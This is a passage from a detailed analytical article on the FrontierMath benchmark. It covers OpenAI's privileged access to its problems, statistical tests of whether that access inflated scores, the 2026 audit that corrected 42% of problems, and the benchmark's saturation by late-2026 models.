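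Version 2 does not appear to have changed the terms. In November 2026, Epoch AI still stated on its page for the new version that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark, and it listed only corrected and removed problems as changes. Epoch AI does not say on the page how many problems are held out. The update removed five private problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4, so 48 to 53 held-out problems should remain in Tiers 1–3 and 13 to 20 in Tier 4, unless Epoch AI has changed the split.

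The problem statements are useful to OpenAI even without the solutions. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on the base set 16 times and sent the answers to Epoch AI for grading. Google could not do this with its AI co-mathematician, whose developers saw neither the Tier 4 problems nor the system's working files during the test, according to *AI co-mathematician*. OpenAI can therefore test a new system on FrontierMath whenever it likes, with whatever tools and computing power it chooses, while its competitors depend on Epoch AI.

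### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. The commenter agreed, but thought that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower reported a violation.

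Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a more specific account, quoted in the forum user bruce's summary of the dispute. He said that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o1 or o3, and that it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version of the model. This is plausible, since the mathematicians had started writing problems only around September 2024. The LessWrong contractor, who had passed on a rumor that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that the rumor was wrong if McAleese's account was true. Glazer also believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without its own test.

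McAleese's statement covers only those two models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, more than a year after it received most of the base set.

The verbal promise is also narrower than McAleese's statement, because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can run the test on many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Several commenters considered this the main problem. If Epoch AI had kept FrontierMath entirely private, OpenAI would still have received a score for each finished model, but it could not have used the problems to guide development. One commenter thought some contributors had probably meant their problems to warn of dangerous progress, and called it a betrayal of trust to give OpenAI work that could speed up that progress. Another disagreed and thought informing the world was probably worth some acceleration.

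*First Proof* (2026), the paper behind the proof-based test described earlier, adds that FrontierMath's format suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. A program that can grade 290 answers for a benchmark can also grade them during training.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) discusses FrontierMath under the heading of gaming, alongside Meta's Llama 4, and concludes that the deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". For FrontierMath, by contrast, there is good evidence of a conflict of interest and of secrecy about it, but outsiders can look for misuse only indirectly, by comparing scores on the problems OpenAI can see with scores on those it cannot.

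### What the held-out comparison measures

If OpenAI's access gives its models an unfair advantage, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has ("seen" problems) than on the held-out ones. But the gap between the two scores has other causes too:

seen score − held-out score = advantage from access + difference in difficulty + chance.

Some advantages do not show up in the gap between scores on the seen and held-out problems. Since OpenAI has all the statements in Tiers 1–3, its staff could in principle solve the held-out problems themselves or write similar ones for training. That would raise both scores, so the comparison would not detect it. This does not apply to Tier 4, where OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the held-out problems. The gap would also not show that OpenAI had used the seen problems to choose between model versions if the improvement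 carried over to the held-out ones. The model would then really be better at problems of this kind, but the commenters who suspected such use would still have been right.

If Epoch AI had chosen the held-out problems at random from the whole set, they should be about as hard, on average, as the rest. But for Tiers 1–3, it apparently chose only from newer problems. Besiroglu and colleagues state that Epoch AI withheld solutions at random from the problems added in the early 2025 version, and Montti quotes Glazer saying the same. If the older problems kept their tiers, about 75 of the 120 problems added by February 2025 were Tier 3. A random draw from the added problems would therefore be about 63% Tier 3, compared with about 35% for the problems OpenAI can see in full.

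A model with no unfair advantage would therefore usually score lower on the held-out problems. Suppose it solves 75% of Tier 1, 55% of Tier 2 and 35% of Tier 3. It would score about 52% on the seen problems and 45% on the held-out ones. This 7-point gap would come only from the mix of tiers.

Comparing the two groups within each tier would remove most of this bias. Comparing the held-out problems only with the others that Epoch AI added at the same time would also remove most of it, but would leave only about 67 seen problems.

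### GPT-5.4 Pro and the reversed gap

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the seen problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the held-out ones. These percentages correspond to 123 of 237 and 22 of 53. If the model's true success rate is the same share p in both groups, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems. With p = 0.5 this is 7.6 points, so the gap of 10.4 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 17% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%.

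In Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out problems, solving 11 of 20 (55%) compared with seven of the 28 seen problems (25%). The same calculation, a z-test, gives a p-value of 0.03, which would count as significant, but it relies on an approximation that is rough for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting all the ways 18 correct answers could fall among the 48 problems. It gives 0.07, which would not count as significant. Epoch AI described neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps as statistically significant, although the Tier 4 gap's significance depends on the test used.

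Epoch AI had also published the split between held-out and other problems for two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and Epoch AI reported that five of them were held out, compared with about three expected from an even spread. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 held-out problems and five of the other 28.

| Model and problems | Seen | Held out | Gap | p-value, z-test | p-value, Fisher |
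|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Epoch AI correctly concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But the result is significant on either test and still needs explaining, since seeing a solution should not make a model worse at the problem. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for AI models. The three models' results are not independent evidence of this, because related models tend to solve the same problems.

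If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison could hide an advantage from access to the seen problems. Without that access, GPT-5.4 Pro might have scored 10% on the seen problems and 55% on the held-out ones. Its actual 25% on the seen problems would then include 15 points from access, even though it scored far higher on the held-out ones.

Models from other developers could settle this. They have no access to either group of solutions, so any gap in their scores must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting their gap from that of an OpenAI model would leave the advantage from access, plus chance:

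(OpenAI seen − OpenAI held out) − (other seen − other held out).

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested Google's and xAI's models alongside GPT-5 Pro but reported the split only for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI should already have the data for the comparison.

### How large an advantage could go unnoticed

A test with a 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap only if the gap is at least about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 21 points for Tiers 1–3 and about 40 points for Tier 4. Only a very large advantage would reliably show up in the Tier 4 comparison, and OpenAI's access is most limited in that tier.

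Smaller advantages could still matter. If access to the solutions had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's success rate on the seen problems by 10 percentage points, it would have added about 24 correct answers and raised the overall score on Tiers 1–3 by about 8 points. The comparison would have detected such an advantage only about a quarter of the time, even if the two groups of problems were equally difficult. The actual result is compatible with a true gap of about −4 to 25 points.

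A different split would help only a little. Holding out half of the 290 problems would reduce the detectable gap from 21 points to about 16. To detect a gap of 10 points reliably, Epoch AI would need about 390 problems in each half, for a total nearly three times the size of the base set. Repeated runs would even out a model's luck on individual problems, but would not change which problems ended up in each half.

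The published comparisons make it unlikely that OpenAI's models had memorized the solutions, since a model that had memorized them would have scored close to 100% on the problems OpenAI had seen. The comparisons cannot rule out smaller benefits from training on similar problems or using the benchmark during development.

### Are private problems worth the cost?

The main argument for keeping problems private is that published ones end up in training data. Son and colleagues say that withholding problems makes a benchmark last longer but reduces transparency and reproducibility.

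When Epoch AI tests a model through its developer's own servers, the developer receives the statements of even private problems and could in principle retrieve them from its logs. A commenter who had called this unlikely before the o3 announcement later became less sure. Because of this risk, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. Connection errors there were so frequent that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 base problems instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

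Outsiders also have to trust Epoch AI about the quality and difficulty of the problems, because they cannot check whether a Tier 3 problem is harder than a Tier 2 problem or whether a problem's reference answer is correct. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review had found errors in about one problem in 20, far fewer than the 2026 audit found. Publishing the problems would have let mathematicians examine any they doubted, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone spotted the errors sooner, since the misprint in the first public sample went unreported for four months.

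Independent laboratories also cannot rerun the test to check a score. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) similarly criticizes FrontierMath's collection of unsolved problems because its checking programs are private and researchers must pay to use them.

Any private benchmark has these drawbacks, and some of them might be acceptable for a test that no developer had seen. OpenAI's ownership also gives it an advantage over other developers, which is not necessary to protect the problems from leaks. Epoch AI could have kept the same problems from every developer if it had found a funder who agreed to those terms.

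Glazer's idea of testing all the models on about 30 new problems a month and then publishing them would avoid both the secrecy and the unequal access, because every developer would meet the problems for the first time and anyone could check them afterwards. But a score near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so one month's results could not reliably distinguish models of similar strength. A year's supply would be 360 problems, more than FrontierMath contains, and would cost between $108,000 and $360,000 in problem writers' fees alone at the rates Epoch AI advertises. Epoch AI would also have to own the problems or have the owner's permission to publish them.

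Epoch AI did choose to publish a benchmark it announced in 2026, which consists of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August that year. It expects solutions to enter models' training data eventually, so it plans to drop the problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair to newer models, but it penalizes older ones, because any problem that an older model was the first to solve will drop out of the comparison once newer models could have read the solution.

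## The 2026 audit and the corrected version

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced version 1 of FrontierMath with version 2, after correcting or removing 42% of the original problems. Almost all earlier scores are for version 1. Correct answers to many of the faulty problems earned no credit, so models were better at this mathematics than their scores indicated.

### From one in twenty to 42%

| Date | Share of problems | What the figure counts |
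|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Errors found in a second review |
| 2025 | 7–10% | Epoch AI's original estimate, and the more cautious figure that Greg Burnham assumed |
| 11 May 2026 | About 33% | Problems with fatal errors, according to an AI-assisted review |
| 12 June 2026 | 42% | Problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed |

Over those nineteen months, Epoch AI found more of the errors that were already in the problems. The true error rate was at least four times even Burnham's cautious estimate of 10%.

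If the 2024 problems had the same error rate as the full set, the second review that Besiroglu and colleagues described caught only about one error in eight. Cost was probably a major reason. A reviewer who reads the author's solution can easily miss the same mistake the author missed. Solving the problem independently is a much better check, but at four hours each, the 300 base problems would have taken specialists 1,200 hours, and some problems take days. By 2026, a language model could attempt all of them for the price of one benchmark run.

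### How the audit worked

量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models on FrontierMath, and that Epoch AI then began an independent audit. OpenAI was better placed than any other developer to notice the errors because its staff had the solutions to 265 of the 338 private problems and could compare a model's answer with the author's to work out which was right. The access that critics had objected to therefore seems to have helped reveal the errors.

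Epoch AI first had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, flag suspicious problems. On 11 May, it announced that it believed most of the flags were valid and would publish new scores on a corrected set. Mathematicians then reviewed the problems one by one, and Version 2 came out on 12 June.

The models flagged about a third of the 350 problems in May, or roughly 117, and Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 147. Even if every flag was right, about 30 more faulty problems were identified later, either because the mathematicians found errors that the models had missed or because the screening continued.

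The guessproof format makes this kind of screening more reliable. If two models from different companies give the same 13-digit integer and the author has a different one, the models are very unlikely to have agreed by chance. Either both models made the same mistake or the author made one, and an author error becomes more likely as models improve.

A study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gives an idea of how often the answer key is wrong when models dispute it. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer key, and the models' shared answer was correct for 61. Replacing the key with the models' answer each time would have given no assurance of being right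 on the other eight. The mathematicians' review was therefore necessary, especially since FrontierMath problems are far harder than MMLU questions.

Screening with models is also less reliable for problems that neither model can solve. The models then have no good answer to compare with the author's, and can only look for inconsistencies in the text. They were therefore probably most likely to miss errors in the hardest problems.

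### What was wrong with the problems

Epoch AI gives the number of corrected and removed problems for each set.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The two sets had similar error rates, and the 5-point difference is well within chance for a set of 50 problems. Epoch AI repaired almost all the faulty base problems and removed only 4% of them, but it removed 37% of the faulty Tier 4 problems. Tier 4 problems were probably harder to repair because each can rest on weeks of one specialist's research. If a step in that research is wrong, finding the right answer may take a long time, and few other people could do it.

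Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The first sample problem, which asks for the number of solutions to an equation in a finite field, shows how this can happen. Its answer is 5^18 + 6·5^9 + 1. Replacing the first plus sign with a minus sign would have made the reference answer 3,814,685,546,876, which is off by about six parts in a million. A human grader reading a good solution might well notice the slip, but the checking program would only compare the two integers and give every correct solution zero.

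That example is hypothetical because the corrected private problems are still secret. In the known cases, errors also occurred outside the reference answers. The misprinted formula that David Matolcsi found was in a problem's statement, and one of the two faults fixed in the January 2026 Tier 4 repair was in a grading program. Version 2 changed both problem statements and the procedures for checking answers, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

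If a problem statement contains an error, such as Matolcsi's misprint, a model may still get the point by working out what the author intended. A wrong reference answer is worse, because a model can get the point only by making the author's mistake.

### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Let f be the share of problems on which a correct answer earns nothing, and q the share of the remaining, sound problems that a model solves. Its score is then

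score = (1 − f)·q.

Even a perfect model, with q = 1, can score at most 1 − f, which is 90% at Burnham's assumed rate of 10% and 58% at the audited rate of 42%.

The ceilings for the private sets are slightly uncertain, because some of the corrected problems may have been public. All twelve removed problems were private, since the number of public ones did not change. That leaves these ranges, on the assumption that every error was fatal:

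| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems in version 1 | 290 | 48 |
| Faulty | 118–128 | 17–19 |
| Sound | 162–172 | 29–31 |
| Highest possible score | 56–59% | 60–65% |

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, with 145 correct answers. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, those answers earned 84–90% of the available points. On the same assumption, the 23 Tier 4 problems that Google's AI co-mathematician solved were 48% of the set but 74–79% of the sound problems.

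Matolcsi had complained that outsiders could not interpret the scores, but the people running the test did not know what the maximum was either.

### Why unsolved problems are suspect

Stronger models solve more of the sound problems, while the fatally flawed ones stay unsolved. The flawed problems therefore make up a growing share of whatever is left. If s is the share of sound problems that models have solved at least once, then

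faulty share of the unsolved problems = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

If ten of a benchmark's 100 problems are faulty and models have solved half of the 90 sound ones, 55 problems remain, and 18% of those are faulty. When models have solved 81 of the sound problems, 19 remain, and more than half of those are faulty. A benchmark with a modest error rate can therefore seem reliable for years and then become misleading at high scores, when people most want to know what the remaining problems are like.

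In October 2025, Burnham counted 125 of the 290 private base problems (43%) that no model had ever solved. If the error rate were 10%, 29 of the 290 would be faulty, so errors could explain at most 23% of the unsolved problems, and the rest must have been too hard for the models of the time. At the audited rate, 118 to 128 would be faulty, enough to account for all or nearly all of the 125.

On the most extreme reading, models had by then solved practically every base problem that could be solved. This is an upper bound because it assumes that no model ever got credit for a faulty problem, although a model can sometimes infer the intended problem despite a misprint. Epoch AI could measure the actual overlap between faulty and unsolved problems by comparing its list of corrected problems with its list of problems that models had never solved.

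Tier 4 gives some reason to think that many unsolved problems were hard rather than faulty. In October 2025, 39 of its 48 private problems were unsolved. Models solved at least 14 of those before the audit, without any correction to the problems. By May 2026, 23 remained unsolved, and 17 to 19 of the 48 were faulty. The share of unsolved problems that could have been faulty therefore rose from about half to more than 80% in seven months.

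The share of problems that no model has solved is a warning sign that any benchmark's owner can easily compute. It is an upper limit on the share of fatally flawed problems, and it falls as models improve. In October 2025 the limit was 43% for Tiers 1–3, almost exactly the share of problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

### GPT-5.5 before and after

GPT-5.5's reported Tier 4 score rose from 35% on version 1 (17 of 48 problems) to 73% on version 2 (30 of 41). The model was the same, so none of the 38-point increase reflects progress in AI. For comparison, the record on version 1 had risen by 42 points between July 2025 and May 2026.

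| Step | Solved | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| Leave out the seven removed problems | 17 | 41 | 41% |
| Also count all twelve corrected problems as newly solved | 29 | 41 | 71% |
| Version 2, as reported | 30 | 41 | 73% |

If GPT-5.5 had solved none of the seven removed problems, their removal explains about 6 of the 38 points. The model must then have solved 13 more problems on version 2 than on version 1. Epoch AI had corrected only 12, so at least one new correct answer came from a problem that the audit had not changed.

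A perfect result on the corrected problems is unlikely. If GPT-5.5 solved them at the same rate as the whole of version 2, it got about nine of the twelve, and its score on the 29 unchanged problems rose from 17 to 21. Luck could produce a gain of that size. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of ten of those 29 problems and always got the same result on the other 19, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 10 × ¼) ≈ 2.2 problems, so a gain of four would be unusual but not remarkable. A change in the evaluation setup, such as more reasoning effort, could also have contributed.

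GPT-5.5 may also have had a slight advantage on the corrected problems because it helped find the errors. The easiest way to notice that a reference answer is wrong is to work out the right one, so the errors GPT-5.5 found would tend to be in problems it could solve. Errors in problems that neither screening model could solve were more likely to stay in the set and count against every model. This does not seem to have distorted the results much, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was not used in the reported screening, scored 88% on the same tier.

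### What survived the correction

Epoch AI found that the models ranked similarly on version 2 and that all of them scored higher. This follows from the formula for the ceiling. If a correct answer to a faulty problem earns no credit, every model's score shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. The similar rankings therefore suggest that old comparisons between models still hold, but they are not evidence that the faults were minor, because the order would have been the same even with many more errors in the answer key.

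Faulty problems shrank the gaps between models on version 1. With 42% of the problems faulty, two models that solve 70% and 60% of the sound problems would score 41% and 35%, which reduces a 10-point gap to 6 points. Version 1 had 290 private base problems, but only 162 to 172 of them could separate one model from another. Some ties in the old results may therefore have hidden real differences between models.

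The audit invalidated the absolute levels of earlier scores and any trend that spans the change of version on 12 June 2026. If the change is ignored, the top score on Tiers 1–3 appears to rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March to Claude Fable 5's 87% in June. But GPT-5.4 Pro may have already reached 84–90% on the sound problems, so repairs to the benchmark could in principle account for the entire 37-point rise. Fable 5 was probably the better model, since it topped the version 2 leaderboard, but the two percentages cannot show by how much.

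Burnham's estimate that models could eventually reach 70% on version 1 has the same problem, since the highest possible score was below 70% if all the errors were fatal. The human baseline is also out of date. Fifteen of the 23 problems in the MIT competition were not solved by any team, and about ten of the 23 had errors if they were as faulty as the base set as a whole. The competition's comparison between people and o4-mini was still fair, because both were given the same faulty problems. But comparing the 30–50% human baseline with a model's version 2 score would favor the model.

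Errors might partly explain the odd result that OpenAI's models did better on Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen. If 15 of the faulty problems were among the 28 that OpenAI could see and only three were among the 20 held-out ones, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved seven of 13 sound problems in the first group (54% rather than 25%) and 11 of 17 in the second (65% rather than 55%). Nothing public indicates that the errors were this unevenly spread, but Epoch AI could easily check.

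Companies retire old models, so Epoch AI may not always be able to rerun them on version 2. Without new runs, it could still compare old and new models by using the answers it has already collected and scoring only the problems that the audit did not change, which number at least 162 in the base set and 29 in Tier 4. Where only a problem's reference answer changed, it could also regrade the old answers, as it did for one problem in January.

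### Did the audit help or hurt the benchmark?

Version 2 is clearly the better test, because a model can now score close to 100% and a failure is much more likely to mean the model could not do the mathematics. Epoch AI also handled the correction openly. It announced the flagged errors a month before it had new scores, published the number of corrected and removed problems for each set, and kept version 1 available so readers can still look up the old results.

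Model results give some evidence, independent of the reviewers, that version 2 has fewer errors. The answers are hard to guess, so when a model matches a reference answer, that answer is usually correct. Fable 5 matched about 248 of the 285 private base problems in one run, so at most about 37 of them (13%) can still be impossible to answer correctly. By September 2026, models had matched the reference answer to every Tier 4 problem at least once. A match could hide an error only if the model made the same mistake as the problem's author or whoever corrected it, which is possible where models helped with the correction but should be rare.

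The errors weaken the trust that readers can place in a private benchmark. The true error rate was about eight times the one Epoch AI had published, and for a year and a half headlines, forecasts and comparisons with people relied on the benchmark's scores. Almost all the errors made models look weaker than they were, so a reader who used FrontierMath to judge how soon AI would master advanced mathematics would have expected it too late. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that flawed tests can misrepresent what models can do, and so distort safety decisions and research priorities.

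It is also awkward that the warning came from OpenAI, which owns the problems and benefits from higher scores. Favoritism is unlikely, since every model's score rose and a competitor's model took first place. But outsiders cannot check the corrections themselves.

FrontierMath is not the only benchmark with so many errors. In the same article, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming ability, were broken. It used much the same method, in which AI agents reviewed tasks under human supervision and people examined them in a separate campaign. The two benchmarks have little in common except that both are hard and graded by a program. Hard problems take people a lot of work to check, and a program can mark an answer wrong without anyone looking at it.

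In October 2026, Epoch AI began to audit other organizations' tests as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced the project, Benchmark Reviews, as a consistent source of information on the quality of AI benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the next batch of results. Epoch AI had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked enough information to judge four others.

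An outside reviewer of FrontierMath could have examined only the twelve public problems. At least two of them had contained errors before the audit. But with a true error rate of 5%, a set of twelve problems would include two or more faulty ones about 12% of the time, so the public problems alone could not have shown that Epoch AI's estimate was wrong.

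## Saturation in 2026: the tiers side by side and what followed them

The newest models score close to 100% on both sets of corrected problems, and slightly higher on Tier 4 than on the easier base set. The table gives both scores for five models, using only version 2. Epoch AI also reran older models on that version, so the differences between rows are not due to the June 2026 corrections.

| Model | Released | Tiers 1–3 (285 problems) | Tier 4 (41 problems) | Tiers 1–3 minus Tier 4 |
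|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | about 36% | about 5% | +31 points |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 85% | 73% | +12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | By mid-June 2026 | 87% | 88% | −1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 94% | 98% | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | about 94% | 100% | −6 |

Figures marked "about" are approximate, so problem counts based on them could be off by one or two. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% (40 of 41 problems) for Astra. It also lists 88% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for Claude Opus 5, but gives no scores on Tiers 1–3. Published scores for the same model can differ by one problem. For example, OpenAI's table has Fable 5 at 87.8% (36 problems), while 量子位 has it at 90.2% (37).

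### What the separate score added

In the spring of 2026, models had more room to improve on Tier 4 than on the base set. GPT-5.5 left about 15% of the base set and 27% of Tier 4 unsolved. Fable 5 then gained about two points on the base set and 15 on Tier 4, so anyone who followed only the base score would have seen almost no progress between the two models.

In both cases, however, the gain was about six problems. On Tier 4, Fable 5 missed five problems and GPT-5.5 missed eleven, so the problems that only one of them solved split somewhere between 6–0 and 11–5 in Fable 5's favor. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven between 3% and 21% of the time, depending on the split. Tier 4 made the difference between the models look larger, but it had too few problems to show that the difference was real.

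The separate Tier 4 score was more useful over a longer period. o4-mini solved about 103 of the 285 base problems but only two of the 41 in Tier 4, a gap in solve rates of about four standard errors. Fourteen months later, Fable 5 did equally well on both sets.

Part of that convergence is automatic, because two scores that both approach 100% cannot stay far apart. Odds, the number of solved problems for each unsolved one, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. o4-mini's odds were about 11 times as high on the base set (103 solved, 182 unsolved) as on Tier 4 (2 solved, 39 unsolved). The ratio was about 2 for GPT-5.5 and 0.9 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% range, roughly 0.3 to 2.5, is far below 11. Tier 4 therefore lost most of its extra difficulty for models, and the 100% ceiling only partly explains why the gap closed.

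The starting gap was probably somewhat inflated, though, because the Tier 4 problem writers had revised their drafts until models of o4-mini's generation failed to solve them. O4-mini would probably have scored more than 5% on equally advanced problems not revised this way.

Tier 4 also did not outlast the base set, since Astra scored above 90% on both. The extra tier gave Epoch AI a better view of model progress in 2025 and early 2026 but hardly extended the benchmark's useful life.

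### Could the base set have shown the same thing?

A single score for all 326 private problems would have obscured most of what Tier 4 showed, because Tier 4 would have made up only 13% of it. On that combined score, GPT-5.5 would have received 83% and Fable 5 87%.

Separate scores for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 would have been more informative. The private base set contains about 114 Tier 3 problems, nearly three times as many as Tier 4. GPT-5.5 missed about 43 base problems. If all of them were in Tier 3, it scored 62% on that tier, and if it missed the same share of each tier, it scored 85%. Its 73% on Tier 4 is in the middle of that range, so Tier 3 alone might have shown as much room for improvement as Tier 4. A Tier 3 score would also have been more precise, with a standard error of about 4 points at a score of 73%, compared with 7 for Tier 4. Epoch AI could have reported separate scores without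 any new problems or runs.

A hard subset can also be defined as the problems a given model failed to solve. o4-mini missed about 182 of the base problems. GPT-5.5 solved about 242 in total. o4-mini had solved at most 103 of those, so GPT-5.5 must have solved at least 139 of the 182 that o4-mini missed, or 76%. The same calculation gives at least 80% for Fable 5 and 90% for Astra. GPT-5.5's minimum is close to its Tier 4 score.

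A subset of this kind has two weaknesses. It can be made only after some model has taken the test, and that model scores zero on it by construction. It also collects flawed problems. A "hard tier" made from the 125 base problems that Epoch AI found unsolved in October 2025 might have tested models mostly on problems that contained errors.

Epoch AI could have shown much of the remaining room for improvement by reporting results in more detail on problems it already had. But Tier 4 also added things that finer reporting could not, including topics from the authors' own research and 20 problems whose statements OpenAI had never seen.

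### Why the harder tier now scores higher

Astra missed about 18 of the 285 base problems and one of the 41 in Tier 4. If those 19 misses were spread at random over all 326 problems, Tier 4 would have 2.4 of them on average, and it would have at most one 28% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.49. Astra's higher score on Tier 4 is therefore no evidence that those problems are easier for it.

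GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 Tier 4 problems, but the p-value is still about 0.14. Tier 4 has so few problems that even a perfect score can't show, at the usual 5% threshold, that a model with 94% on the base set does better on the harder tier. Combining the two results adds little evidence, since related models tend to fail on the same problems.

How developers report scores can widen the gap slightly. OpenAI reports a model's best result across reasoning-effort settings. Picking the best of several runs favors lucky scores, and chance affects scores more when there are fewer problems. At a true success rate of 95%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points on 41 problems and 1.3 on 285.

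Errors that the audit missed are another plausible cause. Models have matched the reference answer to every Tier 4 problem at least once, but any or all of the 18 base problems that Astra failed to solve could be faulty. If 11 were, Astra would have solved 267 of 274 sound problems, or 97%, and the difference from Tier 4 would disappear. That would require an error rate of only 4%. The audit had corrected 123 problems in this set and could have introduced new errors in some of them. Epoch AI had listed no further corrections by 17 November 2026.

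The audit may also have made Tier 4 easier. Epoch AI removed seven of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 (15%) but only five of the 290 in the base set (2%). If the problems nobody could repair were also the hardest, the remaining 41 are no longer a fair sample of the original 48. If Epoch AI had repaired all seven and Astra had failed every one, Astra's score would have been 83%.

Problems that are harder for people may no longer be harder for models. A model that has the specialist knowledge and calculates quickly may fail for other reasons, such as making an error in a long computation or misreading the question, and these mistakes can happen on undergraduate problems too.

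A breakdown of Astra's 18 misses by tier would help test whether the tiers still rank problems by difficulty for Astra. If the misses are spread evenly over the base set, Astra scores about 94% on each of Tiers 1 to 3, and the ratings no longer separate easy problems from hard ones. If all 18 are in Tier 3, Astra scores 84% there and 98% on Tier 4, and Fisher's test of the difference gives p = 0.03. Tier 3 would then appear harder for Astra than Tier 4, unless the misses are due to errors in the problems. Only an intermediate split, such as 12 misses in Tier 3 and six in Tiers 1 and 2, would fit the original ordering with some bad luck.

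Chance alone could explain the reversal, though undetected errors probably contributed. Stronger evidence against the human ratings is that the gap had already closed, with the odds of solving a problem going from 11 times as high on the base set as on Tier 4 to roughly equal.

### The last unsolved Tier 4 problem

By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1 at least once, as Epoch AI reported when GPT-5.4 came out. Six months later, none remained unsolved, although the June corrections had made some of the problems solvable for the first time. 量子位 reported on 12 September that Astra had solved the last one.

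Its author was Jay Pantone, an associate professor at Marquette University, who had also written two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved with numerical shortcuts. Pantone said that AI systems had always found such shortcuts before, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That similarity is better evidence of mathematical ability than the correct answer alone, because the grading program would also have accepted an answer found by a shortcut. He added that it was getting hard to be surprised. By then, Astra had been solving famous open problems for weeks.

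By the middle of the month, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, but not necessarily all in one run by a single model. The count of solved problems includes every recorded attempt by every model, so it can only rise as Epoch AI tests more models. Two models that each miss five problems have together solved the whole set if their misses don't overlap. Astra missed one problem in the run that scored 97.6%.

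Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in version 2, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the result as a perfect score on 50 problems, the size of the full set in version 1.

GPT-6.1 Sol did achieve a perfect run. Yet a model with a 40-in-41 chance on each problem, which is Astra's measured rate, would get all 41 right about 36% of the time:

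(40/41)^41 ≈ 0.36.

A perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%, since a model with that rate would still get one about 5% of the time. Scores of 98% and 100% are therefore practically equivalent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. FrontierMath scores can no longer show whether the two models differ in mathematical ability.

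An index that combines many tests can still separate some models. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, on 16 September Astra had 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, and it set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version.

### Open Problems

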